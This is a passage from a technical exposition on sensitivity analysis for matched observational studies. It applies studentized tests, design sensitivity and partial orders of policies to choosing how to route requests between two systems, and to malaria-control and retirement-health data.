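Exact matches on every feature quickly become scarce. In *A Powerful Approach to the Study of Moderate Effect Modification*, a study of exercise and survival, Lee, Small and Rosenbaum (2017) use a common compromise, matching exactly on some features and closely on the rest. They matched 470 inactive adults to 470 of 1,482 active ones. The two people in each pair had the same sex, smoking status and income bracket. For age, education, diet and the other features, they minimised the total Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two people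 are after allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. Before matching, the shares of the two groups who had worked in the past three months differed by 0.59 standard deviations. After matching, those shares were equal, and the group averages differed by no more than 0.1 standard deviations on any listed feature.

An analyst should match logged requests exactly on every feature that either policy uses. Otherwise a policy might send the two requests in a pair to different systems, and the pair would be neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the disagreement set. For the text of the prompt, the analyst could minimise the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. But κ(x) cancels only when both requests have the same x, so if the match is approximate, Γ must also cover the remaining difference in recorded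 features.

If system 0 handled ten times as many requests as system 1, pairing leaves at least nine tenths of system 0's records unused. Matching each of system 1's requests to several of system 0's uses more of the data, but it limits what a test can do. With pairs, one test can give the tightest bound when the effect is the same for every request and also stay valid for every pattern of varying effects. Fogarty (2019), in *Testing weak nulls in matched observational studies*, found that no test in the usual form can do both in larger sets.

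### Scoring the pairs

In an invented example, a support desk's log yields 5,000 matched pairs of requests, in the same proportions as its traffic. A pair is a win if system 1 succeeded on its request and system 0 failed on the other, a loss if the reverse happened, and a tie if both succeeded or both failed.

| Type of request | Pairs | Wins | Losses | Ties | System 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
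| Code | 1,000 | 240 | 60 | 700 | 18 points |
| Documents | 1,500 | 300 | 150 | 1,050 | 10 points |
| Chat | 2,500 | 300 | 250 | 1,950 | 2 points |

To test whether policy r₂ has a higher value than policy r₁ at a given Γ, the analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Keep only the pairs in the disagreement set.
2. In each pair, let D be the outcome of the request that system 1 handled minus the outcome of the request that system 0 handled. Where r₂ would choose system 0 and r₁ system 1, flip the sign of D.
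3. Compute the score D_Γ = D − k·|D|, where k = (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1).
4. Divide the mean of the n scores by its usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. Statisticians call this studentizing the mean.
5. Conclude that r₂ dominates r₁ at Γ if the result exceeds the normal quantile for the chosen error rate. For a one-sided 5% test, that is 1.645.

The amount subtracted in step 3 is the most that hidden confounding could contribute if the choice of system made no difference. In that case, |D| is the gap between the outcomes of the two requests, and the assignment determines only the sign of D. Under the model, the request with the better outcome goes to system 1 with probability at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The expected value of D is therefore at most k|D|, since Γ/(1 + Γ) − 1/(1 + Γ) = k.

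With success-or-failure outcomes, a win scores 2/(Γ + 1), a loss scores −2Γ/(Γ + 1) and a tie scores zero, so one loss cancels Γ wins. On the code pairs at Γ = 2, each win scores 2/3 and each loss −4/3. The mean score is 0.080, which is 5.6 times its standard error of 0.0144, so the test ranks system 1 first. At Γ = 3.5 the mean is only 0.96 times its standard error, so the test no longer ranks the systems.

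Step 2 flips signs only if the policies are not nested, meaning that each would use system 1 for some requests that the other would not. Suppose one policy uses system 1 only for code requests and the other uses it only for chat requests. To test whether the code policy is better, the analyst keeps the signs of the code pairs and reverses those of the chat pairs, so system 1's 250 losses on chat become wins and its 300 wins become losses. The 3,500 pairs then include 490 wins and 360 losses. The code policy's estimated value is 2.6 points higher over all traffic, but this ranking is significant at the 5% level only up to Γ = 1.22.

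### Validity when effects vary

The argument for subtracting k·|D| assumed that both systems would have done equally well on every request. Rosenbaum's original tests examine this hypothesis of no effect on any request, and this kind of analysis works best for it, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). But it is the wrong hypothesis for comparing policies, because the ranking depends on the average effect, and System 1 may do better than the other system on some requests and worse on others. When effects vary, |D| also depends on which request went to which system, so the argument for subtracting k·|D| no longer applies. Critics of Rosenbaum's approach worried that some combination of varying effects and hidden confounding could make its conclusions wrong.

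Fogarty proved that the average of the scores is still safe to use. The proof takes one pair at a time and holds its four potential outcomes fixed, so only the assignment is random. Let τ be the average of system 1's effects on the two requests. A request's ease is the average of its two potential outcomes. We number the easier request first and let η be its ease minus the other's, so η is not negative. Then D = τ + η if the first request went to system 1, and D = τ − η if the second did.

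The score increases with D, so its expectation is highest when the easier request had the largest permitted probability of going to system 1. That probability is Γ/(1 + Γ), which equals (1 + k)/2. Hence

E[D_Γ] ≤ τ + kη − k · [ (1 + k)/2 · |τ + η| + (1 − k)/2 · |τ − η| ].

What the bracket equals depends on the signs of the two possible differences.

- If τ + η is positive and τ − η is negative, the bracket is η + kτ. The terms in η cancel, and the right-hand side is exactly (1 − k²)τ.
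- If both are positive, the bracket is τ + kη and the right-hand side is (1 − k)(τ + kη). Since η is at most τ, this is no more than (1 − k)(1 + k)τ.
- If both are negative, the bracket is −(τ + kη) and the right-hand side is (1 + k)(τ + kη). Since η is at most −τ, this is no more than (1 + k)(1 − k)τ.

If either difference is zero, the neighbouring cases agree. As 1 − k² = 4Γ/(1 + Γ)², every pair satisfies

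E[D_Γ] ≤ 4Γ/(1 + Γ)² · τ.

The factor in front of τ is the same for every pair, so the inequality also holds for averages. If system 1's average effect over the pairs is zero or negative, the expected mean score is at most zero, however much the effect varies from pair to pair. The same argument works for pairs with a flipped sign, where the two systems swap roles, because the model's limits on assignment are symmetrical.

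The standard error needs its own justification because the pairs have different expected scores. Fogarty shows that the usual formula is conservative. On average, its square exceeds the true variance of the mean by the sum of squared differences between the pairs' expected scores and their average, divided by n(n − 1). If no small group of pairs dominates the total, the mean score is approximately normal in large samples, and the test wrongly ranks a policy first with probability at most the chosen error rate. Other tests of an average effect search for the worst case by numerical optimisation. In paired studies they are typically more conservative, according to *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023), which draws on Fogarty's numerical results.

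In smaller samples the normal quantile can be too lenient. Fogarty built an artificial case with 100 pairs, a true Γ of 4 and effects of +2.5 in half the pairs and −2.5 in the other half. The test rejected the true hypothesis of a zero average effect 8.0% of the time instead of 5%. His remedy replaces the normal quantile with a simulated one. Each round of the simulation gives every |D| a plus sign with probability Γ/(1 + Γ) and a minus sign otherwise, then computes the studentized mean score. The analyst then checks how often the simulated values reach the observed one. This lowered the error rate in the artificial case to 5.4%.

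The simulation is unnecessary for success-or-failure outcomes. When the observed mean score is positive, a simulated result reaches it exactly when the simulated number of wins reaches the observed number. With W wins and L losses, the p-value is therefore the probability of at least W wins in W + L independent draws, each a win with probability Γ/(1 + Γ). This is also Rosenbaum's bound for McNemar's test, the standard test for paired success-or-failure data. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) applied it to mobile phone use and car accidents. The traditional and studentized tests thus agree here, although the justification for the traditional test assumed no effect on anybody. Fogarty found that they were also close on measured outcomes. In four health studies with 20 to 441 pairs each, the traditional test withstood at most about 1% more confounding than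 the studentized one.

### Tipping value and design sensitivity

In a finite sample, a ranking's tipping value also depends on the chosen error rate. *On sensitivity value of pair-matched observational studies* (Zhao, 2017) defines it as the smallest Γ at which the worst-case p-value exceeds that rate. A p-value that assumes no hidden confounding predicts the tipping value poorly. Zhao compared gene activity in 41 matched pairs of male and female brain samples and listed nine measurements with ordinary p-values below 0.01, whose tipping values at the 5% level ranged from 1.57 to 8.10.

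Γ limits the bias in every pair, including the most extreme one. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* points out that a single extreme pair can make the true Γ infinite. In a request log, this would happen if one request could only have gone to system 1. A ranking may therefore be correct even when the true Γ is above the tipping value, but the test cannot then be used to support it.

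More pairs shrink the standard error and raise the tipping value, but only up to a limit, the design sensitivity. With unlimited pairs, the ranking holds as long as the expected score is positive, that is, as long as E[D] > k·E|D|. Solving E[D] = k·E|D| for Γ gives

(E|D| + E[D]) / (E|D| − E[D]).

Zhang and colleagues derive this limit for comparisons of policies, with both expectations taken over the disagreement set and the signs flipped where necessary. The numerator is twice the average gain, counting pairs without a gain as zero, and the denominator is twice the average loss. For ratings, the limit is therefore the total margin of system 1's wins divided by the total margin of its losses. For success-or-failure outcomes it is simply wins divided by losses. (In a single group of look-alike requests, that ratio estimates the odds ratio at which, as the last section showed, a ranking fails.)

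Ties don't affect the limit, but losses lower it substantially. System 1 leads by 18 points on code because it has 240 wins and 60 losses in 1,000 pairs, a ratio of 4. With 400 wins and 220 losses, it would have the same lead, but the limit would be only 1.82. Lee and colleagues point out that, in general, larger and more stable effects withstand more hidden bias.

The tipping value approaches its limit slowly as the number of pairs grows. Measured in k, the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The 1,000 code pairs have a tipping value of 3.20 at the 5% level. Four times as many pairs, with the same proportions of wins and losses, would raise it to 3.57, and its limit is 4. For chat the limit is 1.20, so an operator who thinks that hidden factors could change the odds of assignment by 50% has no reason to collect more chat pairs from the same logging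 process.

### Four policies at the support desk

Suppose the desk is considering four policies. Policy r₀ gives system 1 nothing, r₁ gives it the code, r₂ gives it code and documents, and r₃ gives it everything. The policies are nested, so no signs need flipping. The tipping values below are for one-sided tests at the 5% level, with no correction for the six comparisons.

| Ranking | Wins | Losses | Estimated gain over all traffic | Limit in large samples | Tipping value |
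|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ above r₀ | 240 | 60 | 3.6 points | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| r₂ above r₀ | 540 | 210 | 6.6 points | 2.57 | 2.26 |
| r₃ above r₀ | 840 | 460 | 7.6 points | 1.83 | 1.66 |
| r₂ above r₁ | 300 | 150 | 3.0 points | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| r₃ above r₁ | 600 | 400 | 4.0 points | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| r₃ above r₂ | 300 | 250 | 1.0 point | 1.20 | 1.04 |

These figures use the normal quantile. The binomial calculation lowers the first tipping value to about 3.14 and each of the others by less than 0.02.

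Policy r₃ has the highest estimated value, 7.6 points above r₀, but it is the least robust of the three alternatives to r₀. Policy r₁ would deliver less than half that gain but withstands far more confounding. An analyst who assumed no hidden confounding would choose r₃ and would even find its lead over r₂ statistically significant (p = 0.016), but that lead disappears at Γ = 1.04.

Both r₁ and r₃ send code to system 1, but r₃ is less robust because it adds a large group of requests on which system 1 might be worse. The inequality from the proof can be rearranged to give a lower bound on the average effect, which is the expected score divided by 4Γ/(1 + Γ)². Ignoring sampling error, at Γ = 2 system 1's lead is at least 9 points on code and at least zero on documents, but on chat the bound is −6 points. When these bounds are weighted by traffic, r₁ and r₂ each gain at least 1.8 points over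 r₀. For r₃ the bound is −1.2 points, because the possible loss on chat outweighs the assured gain on code.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the malaria data. The policies that treated only the youngest 20% or the youngest 40% of people were unlikely to be the best if there was no hidden confounding. Yet they were the only ones that still beat treating nobody at Γ = 4, in tests with a 10% error rate. Treating everybody no longer beat treating nobody by Γ = 3.5.

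Switching systems has costs, so an operator may want evidence that the gain exceeds some positive threshold δ. To test for a gain of more than δ over all traffic, Zhang and colleagues subtract δ·(n/m) from each D before scoring, where n is the total number of pairs and m is the number in the disagreement set. This turns every tie into a small loss. If the desk requires r₃ to beat r₀ by more than 2 points, the large-sample limit falls from 1.83 to 1.52.

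### When the pairs do not mirror the traffic

For each request type, the system that handled fewer requests limits the number of matched pairs. If system 1 rarely received chat requests, the log yields few chat pairs, even if chat is common overall. The unweighted test then concerns the average effect over the pairs, which may differ from the average effect over the requests a policy would handle.

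The remedy is to multiply each pair's score by a weight, equal to its type's share of traffic divided by its type's share of pairs, and then compute the mean and standard error of the weighted scores. This is valid because the inequality in the proof holds for each pair separately, and multiplying both sides by a positive weight preserves it. The expected weighted mean is therefore at most 4Γ/(1 + Γ)² times the weighted average effect. The weights may depend on recorded features, but not on outcomes or on which request went to which system.

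Suppose the desk's pairs are as before, but the traffic is 10% code, 20% documents and 70% chat. The weights are then 0.5, 0.67 and 1.4. In the comparison of r₃ with r₀, weighting lowers the ratio of wins to losses from 1.83 to 1.54 and the tipping value from 1.66 to 1.39. The comparisons of r₁ with r₀, r₂ with r₁ and r₃ with r₂ do not change, because each involves only one type of request and so only one weight. Weighting cannot help with a type that has no pairs. An operator can only leave such requests out of the comparison or consider policies that agree on them.

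### An exact method with a smaller tipping value

Fogarty's guarantee for average effects holds only in large samples. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) offers a method for success-or-failure outcomes that controls the error rate with any number of pairs and lets effects vary freely. Its example has 1,000 pairs, with 70 wins, 30 losses, 100 double successes and 800 double failures. Under this method, the conclusion that the treatment helps on average has a tipping value of about 1.03. On the same counts, the studentized test at a one-sided 2.5% level gives about 1.55. An operator who read only the first figure would dismiss a ranking that is moderately robust by the second.

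In routing terms, Wilson's method splits the average effect into two parts. The first is system 1's net effect on the requests it handled, which is the number of successes it caused minus the number it prevented. The second is the net effect it would have had on the requests system 0 handled. For each part, the method finds the pattern of unseen outcomes that is hardest to reject.

System 1 may have had no net effect on the requests it handled. In the pattern hardest to rule out, all 100 of its successes in the double-success pairs would have been failures under system 0, and 100 of its failures in the double-failure pairs would have been successes, so the gains and losses cancel. If system 0 had handled every request, the outcomes would have differed within 300 pairs instead of 100. System 1 received the request that would have succeeded in 170 of those pairs and the one that would have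 failed in the other 130. Chance and slight steering can produce a 170 to 130 split far more easily than a 70 to 30 split. With unlimited pairs in these proportions, a Γ of 170/130 = 1.31 would be enough to explain the split. A mirror-image pattern gives the same figure for the requests that system 0 handled.

When failures outnumber successes, as they do here, this limit is the ratio of the two systems' success rates, 17% and 13%. Wilson concludes that observational data cannot establish a very small relative improvement with confidence.

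Wilson then adds the lower limits for the two parts, and this step accounts for most of the gap. At Γ = 1.31, either net effect can be zero, but not both. The mean score in the example is 0.0267 at that Γ. Dividing it by 4Γ/(1 + Γ)², which is 0.982, gives an average effect of at least 0.0271, ignoring sampling error, or at least 54 extra successes over the 2,000 requests. So if system 1 made no net difference to the requests it received, it would have produced at least 54 more successes than system 0 on the rest. This would mean that the logging policy sent system 0 the requests on which system 1 would have helped most. Adding the two lower limits leaves out this connection, much as subtracting two policies' separate intervals does.

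The stricter error rate matters much less. Wilson's confidence level for the average effect is 90%. To maintain it, the method allows a 2.5% error rate on each side of each part, instead of the 5% it could allow if there were only one part. Testing each part at 5% would raise the tipping value only from 1.03 to 1.07.

One can check this explanation by assuming monotone effects, meaning that system 1 never turns a success into a failure. This assumption rules out the offsetting gains and losses in the hardest patterns, so Wilson's large-sample limit becomes 70/30 = 2.33, the same as the studentized test's. At the 2.5% level, the exact calculation on the 70 wins and 30 losses gives a tipping value of 1.50. Fogarty's simulated version of the test, which does not need the assumption in large samples, gives the same value. The remaining difference between 1.50 and 1.55 comes from the normal quantile.

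The two methods also treat ties differently. The studentized test's limit for the desk's code pairs is 4.00 regardless of the outcomes in the 700 ties. If 500 ties were double successes and 200 were double failures, Wilson's limit without monotone effects would be 440/260 = 1.69, the ratio of the two systems' failure rates.

For ranking policies from a log with thousands of pairs, the studentized test is better because a policy's value depends on both parts of the average effect together. Wilson's method is useful when there are only a few dozen pairs and a large-sample guarantee means little. It can also be used to assess whether system 1 helped on the particular requests it received, which the studentized test does not address.

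## Ordering several policies when some pairs cannot be ranked

The support desk's four policies form six pairs, whose rankings stop holding at different values of Γ. An operator who thinks Γ could be as high as 1.5 can rank some pairs but not others. The resulting partial order is often enough to discard some of the policies.

### Dominance

Zhang and colleagues build the order from one definition. Policy r₂ dominates r₁ at Γ with margin δ if V(r₂) − V(r₁) > δ under every pattern of hidden confounding that Γ allows and that could have produced the data. Plain dominance is the case δ = 0. It is a strict partial order, which means that it has three properties:

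- No policy dominates itself, because V(r) − V(r) is zero under every pattern.
- Two policies cannot dominate each other, because the difference would have to be positive and negative under the same pattern.
- If r₂ dominates r₁ and r₃ dominates r₂, then r₃ dominates r₁. Under any one pattern, V(r₃) − V(r₁) is the sum of two positive differences.

The same arguments work for a positive margin, and in the third case the margins add, so r₃ beats r₁ by more than 2δ. They fail for a negative margin, because every policy would then dominate itself. An operator might choose a negative margin to accept a policy that is at worst slightly inferior.

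At Γ = 1 only one pattern is possible, so of two policies with different values, one always dominates the other. At a larger Γ, r₁ may be ahead under some permitted patterns and r₂ under others, and then neither dominates. An unranked pair is different from a tie. If r₃ tied with both r₁ and r₂, those two would tie with each other, but r₃ can be unranked against both while r₂ dominates r₁.

The definition does not depend on Rosenbaum's model. Guerdan and colleagues bound the difference between two policies under several other assumptions about the hidden confounders, and such bounds would produce a partial order in the same way.

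Dominance is a property of the whole population of requests, while the test from the last section uses a sample. If r₂ does not dominate r₁ at Γ, a 5% test ranks r₂ first at most 5% of the time in large samples. This is because some permitted pattern would produce the same distribution of data with V(r₂) no higher than V(r₁). The 5% limit holds under that pattern, so it also holds under the real one.

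### Reading a Hasse diagram

A Hasse diagram draws a partial order with as few lines as possible. Each policy is a point, and a line runs upward from one policy to another that dominates it, unless a third policy lies between them in the order. One policy therefore dominates another whenever a path that only goes up leads from the second to the first.

The desk's r₀ gives system 1 nothing, r₁ gives it code, r₂ code and documents, and r₃ everything. With one-sided 5% tests and no correction for their number, the pairwise tipping values give these diagrams:

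```
 Γ = 1         Γ = 1.2       Γ = 1.5        Γ = 2

   r₃
   |
   r₂          r₂    r₃      r₂
   |             \  /        |
   r₁             r₁         r₁    r₃      r₁    r₂    r₃
   |              |            \  /          \  /
   r₀             r₀            r₀            r₀
```

At Γ = 1, the log supports a single ranking of all four policies. At Γ = 1.2, r₂ and r₃ can no longer be ranked against each other, but both still rank above r₁. At Γ = 1.5, r₃ can be ranked only against r₀. At Γ = 2, r₁ and r₂ still rank above r₀ but cannot be ranked against each other, and r₃ cannot be ranked against any other policy.

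A line can be missing because the log is too small or because the test could not rank the pair with any amount of data. The second reason applies to the desk, because at Γ = 1.2, 1.5 and 2, every missing ranking has a design sensitivity at or below Γ.

### Maximal policies and policies that beat the baseline

An operator who wants the best policy needs the maximal ones, which no other candidate dominates. In the diagram, they are the points with no line going up. At Γ = 1, the desk's only maximal policy is r₃. At Γ = 1.2 and Γ = 1.5, the maximal policies are r₂ and r₃, and at Γ = 2 they are r₁, r₂ and r₃.

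An operator considering any change from the baseline, here r₀, needs to know which policies dominate it. Zhang and colleagues call these the positive rules. All three alternatives are positive at Γ = 1.5, but only r₁ and r₂ are at Γ = 2.

Increasing Γ can remove rankings but never add them, so the maximal set can only grow and the set of policies that beat the baseline can only shrink. The maximal set is never empty, because moving repeatedly from a policy to one that dominates it must end at a maximal policy when there are finitely many candidates and dominance has no cycles. The baseline is maximal exactly when no policy beats it, which for the desk happens at Γ = 3.20.

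Neither set contains the other. At Γ = 2, r₃ is maximal but does not beat r₀. It is maximal only because the log supports no ranking that involves it, so being maximal is weak evidence in a policy's favour. At Γ = 1.5, r₁ beats r₀ but is not maximal, because r₂ dominates it.

### Controlling errors over many comparisons

Each uncorrected test may go wrong 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one wrong line in a diagram can be higher. Statisticians call that chance the family-wise error rate. Zhang and colleagues set three goals, each with a limit α on the chance of failure:

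- Report a list of rankings that are all correct.
- Report a set of policies that includes every maximal policy.
- Report a set of policies that all beat the baseline.

When data are scarce, the safe list for the second goal is too long and the safe list for the third is too short. With no data, the second list includes every candidate and the third is empty. A long list of possibly best policies may therefore reflect a small log, but any policy on the third list has evidence behind it.

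The simplest way to meet all three goals is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of hypotheses. Four policies form six pairs, which give 12 hypotheses because either policy in a pair might be the better one. With α = 5%, each test then has an error rate of 0.42%, and the score it must exceed rises from 1.645 to 2.64.

| Ranking | Tipping value, uncorrected | Tipping value, Bonferroni over 12 |
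|---|---|---|
| r₁ above r₀ | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| r₂ above r₀ | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| r₃ above r₀ | 1.66 | 1.57 |
| r₂ above r₁ | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| r₃ above r₁ | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| r₃ above r₂ | 1.04 | fails at Γ = 1 |

Of the four diagrams, the correction changes only the one for Γ = 1, which loses the line from r₂ to r₃ and becomes the same as the diagram for Γ = 1.2. The correction can also matter at values of Γ between those drawn. At Γ = 1.6, the uncorrected tests still put r₃ above r₀ and r₂ above r₁, but the corrected tests do neither.

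The Bonferroni correction is more conservative than necessary, especially in a sensitivity analysis. Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses*, give three reasons. First, even without hidden confounding, the correction adds up error rates as if no two errors ever occurred together. Second, when Γ exceeds 1, the pattern of hidden confounding that makes a false positive most likely in one direction makes one less likely in the other, but the correction adds both at their maximum rates. Third, the worst pattern for one hypothesis is often not the worst for another.

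Fogarty and Small (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Comparisons in Matched Observational Studies*, address the last problem for studies with several outcomes. Their method requires a single pattern of hidden confounding to account for all the outcomes at once, which makes the analysis more powerful without raising the family-wise error rate. The desk would gain less from this method because its policies are nested. All six rankings in the table have the same worst case, in which the more promising request of each pair tends to go to system 1. Worst-case patterns conflict only when the six opposite hypotheses are included, or among policies that are not nested.

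### Testing in a planned order

Zhang and colleagues avoid dividing α by using part of the data to decide what to test first. To order all the candidates at a chosen Γ, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Split the matched pairs at random into a planning sample and a testing sample.
2. For each possible ranking, use the planning sample to estimate the means, variances and covariance of D and |D| over the disagreement set.
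3. From these, predict the chance that the ranking will pass its test in the testing sample, and sort the rankings from the most likely to the least.
4. Test them in that order, each at the full error rate α, and stop at the first one that fails.
5. Draw the Hasse diagram from the rankings that passed.

The prediction in step 3 uses the large-sample distribution of the tipping value. On the scale of k, this distribution is roughly normal and centred somewhat below the design sensitivity. A ranking's predicted power is the chance that its tipping value exceeds the chosen Γ.

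(The 2020 preprint words step 4 differently. It continues "until one hypothesis is rejected", which would end the procedure at its first success. The hypothesis being tested is that the ranking does not hold, so a ranking passes when its hypothesis is rejected. The preprint's own malaria example carries on after rejections and stops at a hypothesis that it could not reject.)

No correction for multiple testing is needed because the procedure stops at the first ranking that fails its test. If some rankings in the sequence are wrong, the procedure can make an error only by passing the earliest of them, and a test at rate α does that with probability at most α. This argument requires an order that does not depend on the testing sample, so the planning pairs must be separate from that sample.

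The lines in the diagram may also imply rankings that the analyst never tested or that failed their own test. If r₁ is above r₀ and r₂ is above r₁, the diagram also places r₂ above r₀. These implied rankings don't increase the chance that the diagram contains an error, because an implied ranking can be wrong only if one of the tested rankings that imply it is wrong too. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any method of choosing the tested rankings, including Bonferroni.

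To find the maximal policies, the analyst can shorten the sequence by keeping only the comparison most likely to defeat each policy, since one defeat is enough to exclude it. To find the policies that beat the baseline, the analyst keeps only the comparisons with the baseline.

Setting pairs aside for planning weakens every test, but the lower cut-off can more than compensate. A ranking's score grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so exceeding 1.645 on three quarters of the pairs is about as hard as exceeding 1.645/√0.75 = 1.90 on all of them. The Bonferroni cut-off for 12 hypotheses is 2.64. Suppose the true proportions of wins and losses match those in the desk's log, and the ranking of r₃ above r₀ at Γ = 1.6 is tested third, after two rankings that are almost certain to pass. It would pass about 64% of the time with 3,750 testing pairs, compared with about 37% using Bonferroni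 and all 5,000 pairs.

A fixed sequence stops at the first failure, even if a later test would have succeeded. At Γ = 1.6, the desk's rankings of r₃ above r₀ and r₂ above r₁ have almost the same predicted power, so the planning sample would order them more or less by chance. If the one tested first failed, the other would not be tested.

### Malaria control in Nigeria

Zhang and colleagues' main example comes from the Garki Project, a study that the World Health Organization and the Nigerian government ran from 1969 to 1976. The treatment combined insecticide spraying with frequent mass administration of an antimalarial drug, and the outcome was the fall in malaria parasites in blood samples. In *Effect Modification and Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies*, Hsu, Small and Rosenbaum (2013) had matched 1,560 treated people to untreated ones and found that it would take far more hidden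 confounding to explain away the apparent benefit in the 447 pairs of young children than in the full sample.

The six candidate rules, r₀ to r₅ in the original, treat the youngest 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of people, and the table names each rule by that share. The middle four have age limits of 7, 20, 31 and 41. The study used half the pairs for planning and half for testing, with α = 10%. The last two columns require a gain of more than δ, measured as the fall in parasites per millilitre of blood, averaged over everyone in the study.

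| Γ | Maximal rules | Beat treating nobody | Beat it by more than 2 | Beat it by more than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.3 | 60% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% |
| 1.5 | 40% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 1.8 | 40% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% | none |
| 2.5 | 40% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 20% to 60% | none |
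| 3 | 20% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 20%, 40% | none |
| 3.5 | 20% to 100% | 20% to 60% | none | none |
| 4 | 20% to 100% | 20%, 40% | none | none |
| 6 | all six | none | none | none |

As at the support desk, the broad rules lose their lead over the baseline first. Zhao (2021) concludes more generally in *Towards Reliable Inference for Precision Medicine* that a rule's estimated value assuming no confounding is a poor guide to its robustness.

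Requiring a minimum gain instead disadvantages narrow rules, because a rule that treats a fifth of the people cannot raise the average over everyone by much. At Γ = 1.5, the 20% rule is the only alternative that fails to show a gain of more than 6. At Γ = 1.8, the broader rules fail too, leaving only the 40% rule. An operator with high switching costs would have the same problem, because the policies with the most robust rankings may gain too little to be worth adopting.

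At Γ = 2, the planned sequence for the maximal set had six comparisons. The first two passed, showing that the 40% rule beats both treating nobody and the 20% rule. The third, which compared the 100% rule with the 80% rule, failed, so the procedure stopped and kept the 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% rules in the set. For the full order at the same Γ, the planned sequence gave seven rankings and Bonferroni gave five, according to slides from a January 2021 talk by Zhao, one of Zhang's co-authors. The five put every alternative above treating nobody, and the two extra rankings put the 40% and 60% rules above the 20% rule.

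Across the nine values of Γ up to 4, the planned sequence used half the data and made every discovery that Bonferroni made, plus one or two more each time, largely because its cut-off is lower. Six rules give 30 hypotheses, so at α = 10% Bonferroni requires a score of 2.71. The planned sequence tests one hypothesis at a time on half the pairs, which is equivalent to requiring 1.81 on all of them.

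The matching was coarse, however. *A subgroup-aware scoring approach to the study of effect modification* (2024), which reuses the data, confirms that age and gender were the only individual characteristics matched. Γ therefore has to be large enough to cover the bias from all other differences between treated and untreated people. So the most robust result, that treating the young beats treating nobody at Γ = 4, deserves much more confidence than the ranking of the broad rules at Γ = 1.

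### Late retirement and health

The second example has rules that are not nested. Zhang and colleagues used the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of older Americans, to ask whether retiring between 65 and 70, rather than earlier, improves self-rated health at 70. They formed 1,858 pairs, matched exactly on year of birth, gender, occupation and whether the person had a partner. They used a quarter of the pairs for planning.

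Gender and type of work (white-collar or blue-collar) divide people into four groups. A rule can assign late retirement to any combination of these groups, so there are 16 rules. The results are easiest to follow if we look at which groups the surviving rules have in common.

| Γ | Maximal rules | Rules that beat early retirement for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3: everyone; everyone except white-collar women; everyone except blue-collar men | 12: all that include white-collar men or blue-collar women |
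| 1.2 | 4: all that include both white-collar men and blue-collar women | 11: the same, less the rule for white-collar workers only |
| 1.35 | 8: all that include blue-collar women | 2: blue-collar women alone; blue-collar women and white-collar men |

At Γ = 1.2, every rule in the maximal set assigns late retirement to the same two groups, but the rules differ on the other two. At Γ = 1.35, they all give the same assignment to only one group. The two rules that still beat early retirement for everyone at Γ = 1.35 were not maximal at Γ = 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that late retirement "perhaps" helps blue-collar women more than others.

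That caution is justified. They also compared Γ = 1.2 with the influence of recorded characteristics such as smoking and education, but the characteristics they matched or balanced do not include health before retirement. Poor health makes people stop working early and also predicts poor health at 70. Such an obvious confounder could exceed a Γ of 1.35, and then no ranking would remain. The example is therefore more useful for showing how rankings are lost as Γ increases than for deciding when to retire.

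### Simulated comparisons of the procedures

Zhang and colleagues simulated matched pairs with known effects to measure how often each procedure finds the right rules. In one setting, five groups of people had average effects of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. In another, ten groups had the same list of effects, with each entry used twice. Rule i treated the first i groups. Zhang and colleagues repeated each simulation 1,000 times with α = 5% and counted the rules that each procedure identified as better than treating nobody.

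Besides Bonferroni and the power-ordered sequence, they tried a sequence that tests the rules in order of their estimated value at Γ = 1. These are the average numbers of rules found with 250 pairs per group:

| Groups | Γ | Rules to find | Bonferroni, all pairs | By power, 25% for planning | By power, 50% for planning | By value, 25% for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 4 | 2.54 | 2.64 | 2.30 | 0.73 |
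| 5 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.46 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9 | 6.80 | 7.06 | 6.30 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 6 | 2.41 | 2.73 | 2.34 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

At Γ = 1 all the procedures found essentially every rule. At larger Γ, ordering by estimated value did very badly. All the effects are positive, so the rule with the highest value treats everybody, and it is also the least robust. The sequence tests that rule first, usually fails and stops. The same would probably happen at the desk at Γ = 2. Ordering by value would begin with r₃, whose large-sample limit against r₀ is 1.83, and would probably report nothing, although r₁ and r₂ both beat r₀.

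The advantage of power ordering over Bonferroni is much smaller. With a quarter of the pairs set aside for planning, power ordering found about 4% more rules at Γ = 1.8. At Γ = 3 with ten groups, it found twice as many, but the averages were only 0.42 and 0.20 out of two rules, so both procedures usually found nothing. Setting aside half the pairs did worse than Bonferroni at the moderate values of Γ. This is unsurprising with five hypotheses, because a 5% test on half the pairs is equivalent to a cut-off of 2.33 on all of them, which is the cut-off Bonferroni requires.

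Bonferroni's family-wise error rate stayed at or below 3% in these settings, while the power-ordered sequence sometimes reached 7%, above its 5% target. Part of the excess seems to come from how the simulation counted errors. If the simulated differences had a standard deviation of 1, which roughly reproduces the reported power, then the rule that treats everyone has a limit of Γ = 1.81. Selecting that rule at Γ = 1.8 would be correct, but the simulation counted it as an error.

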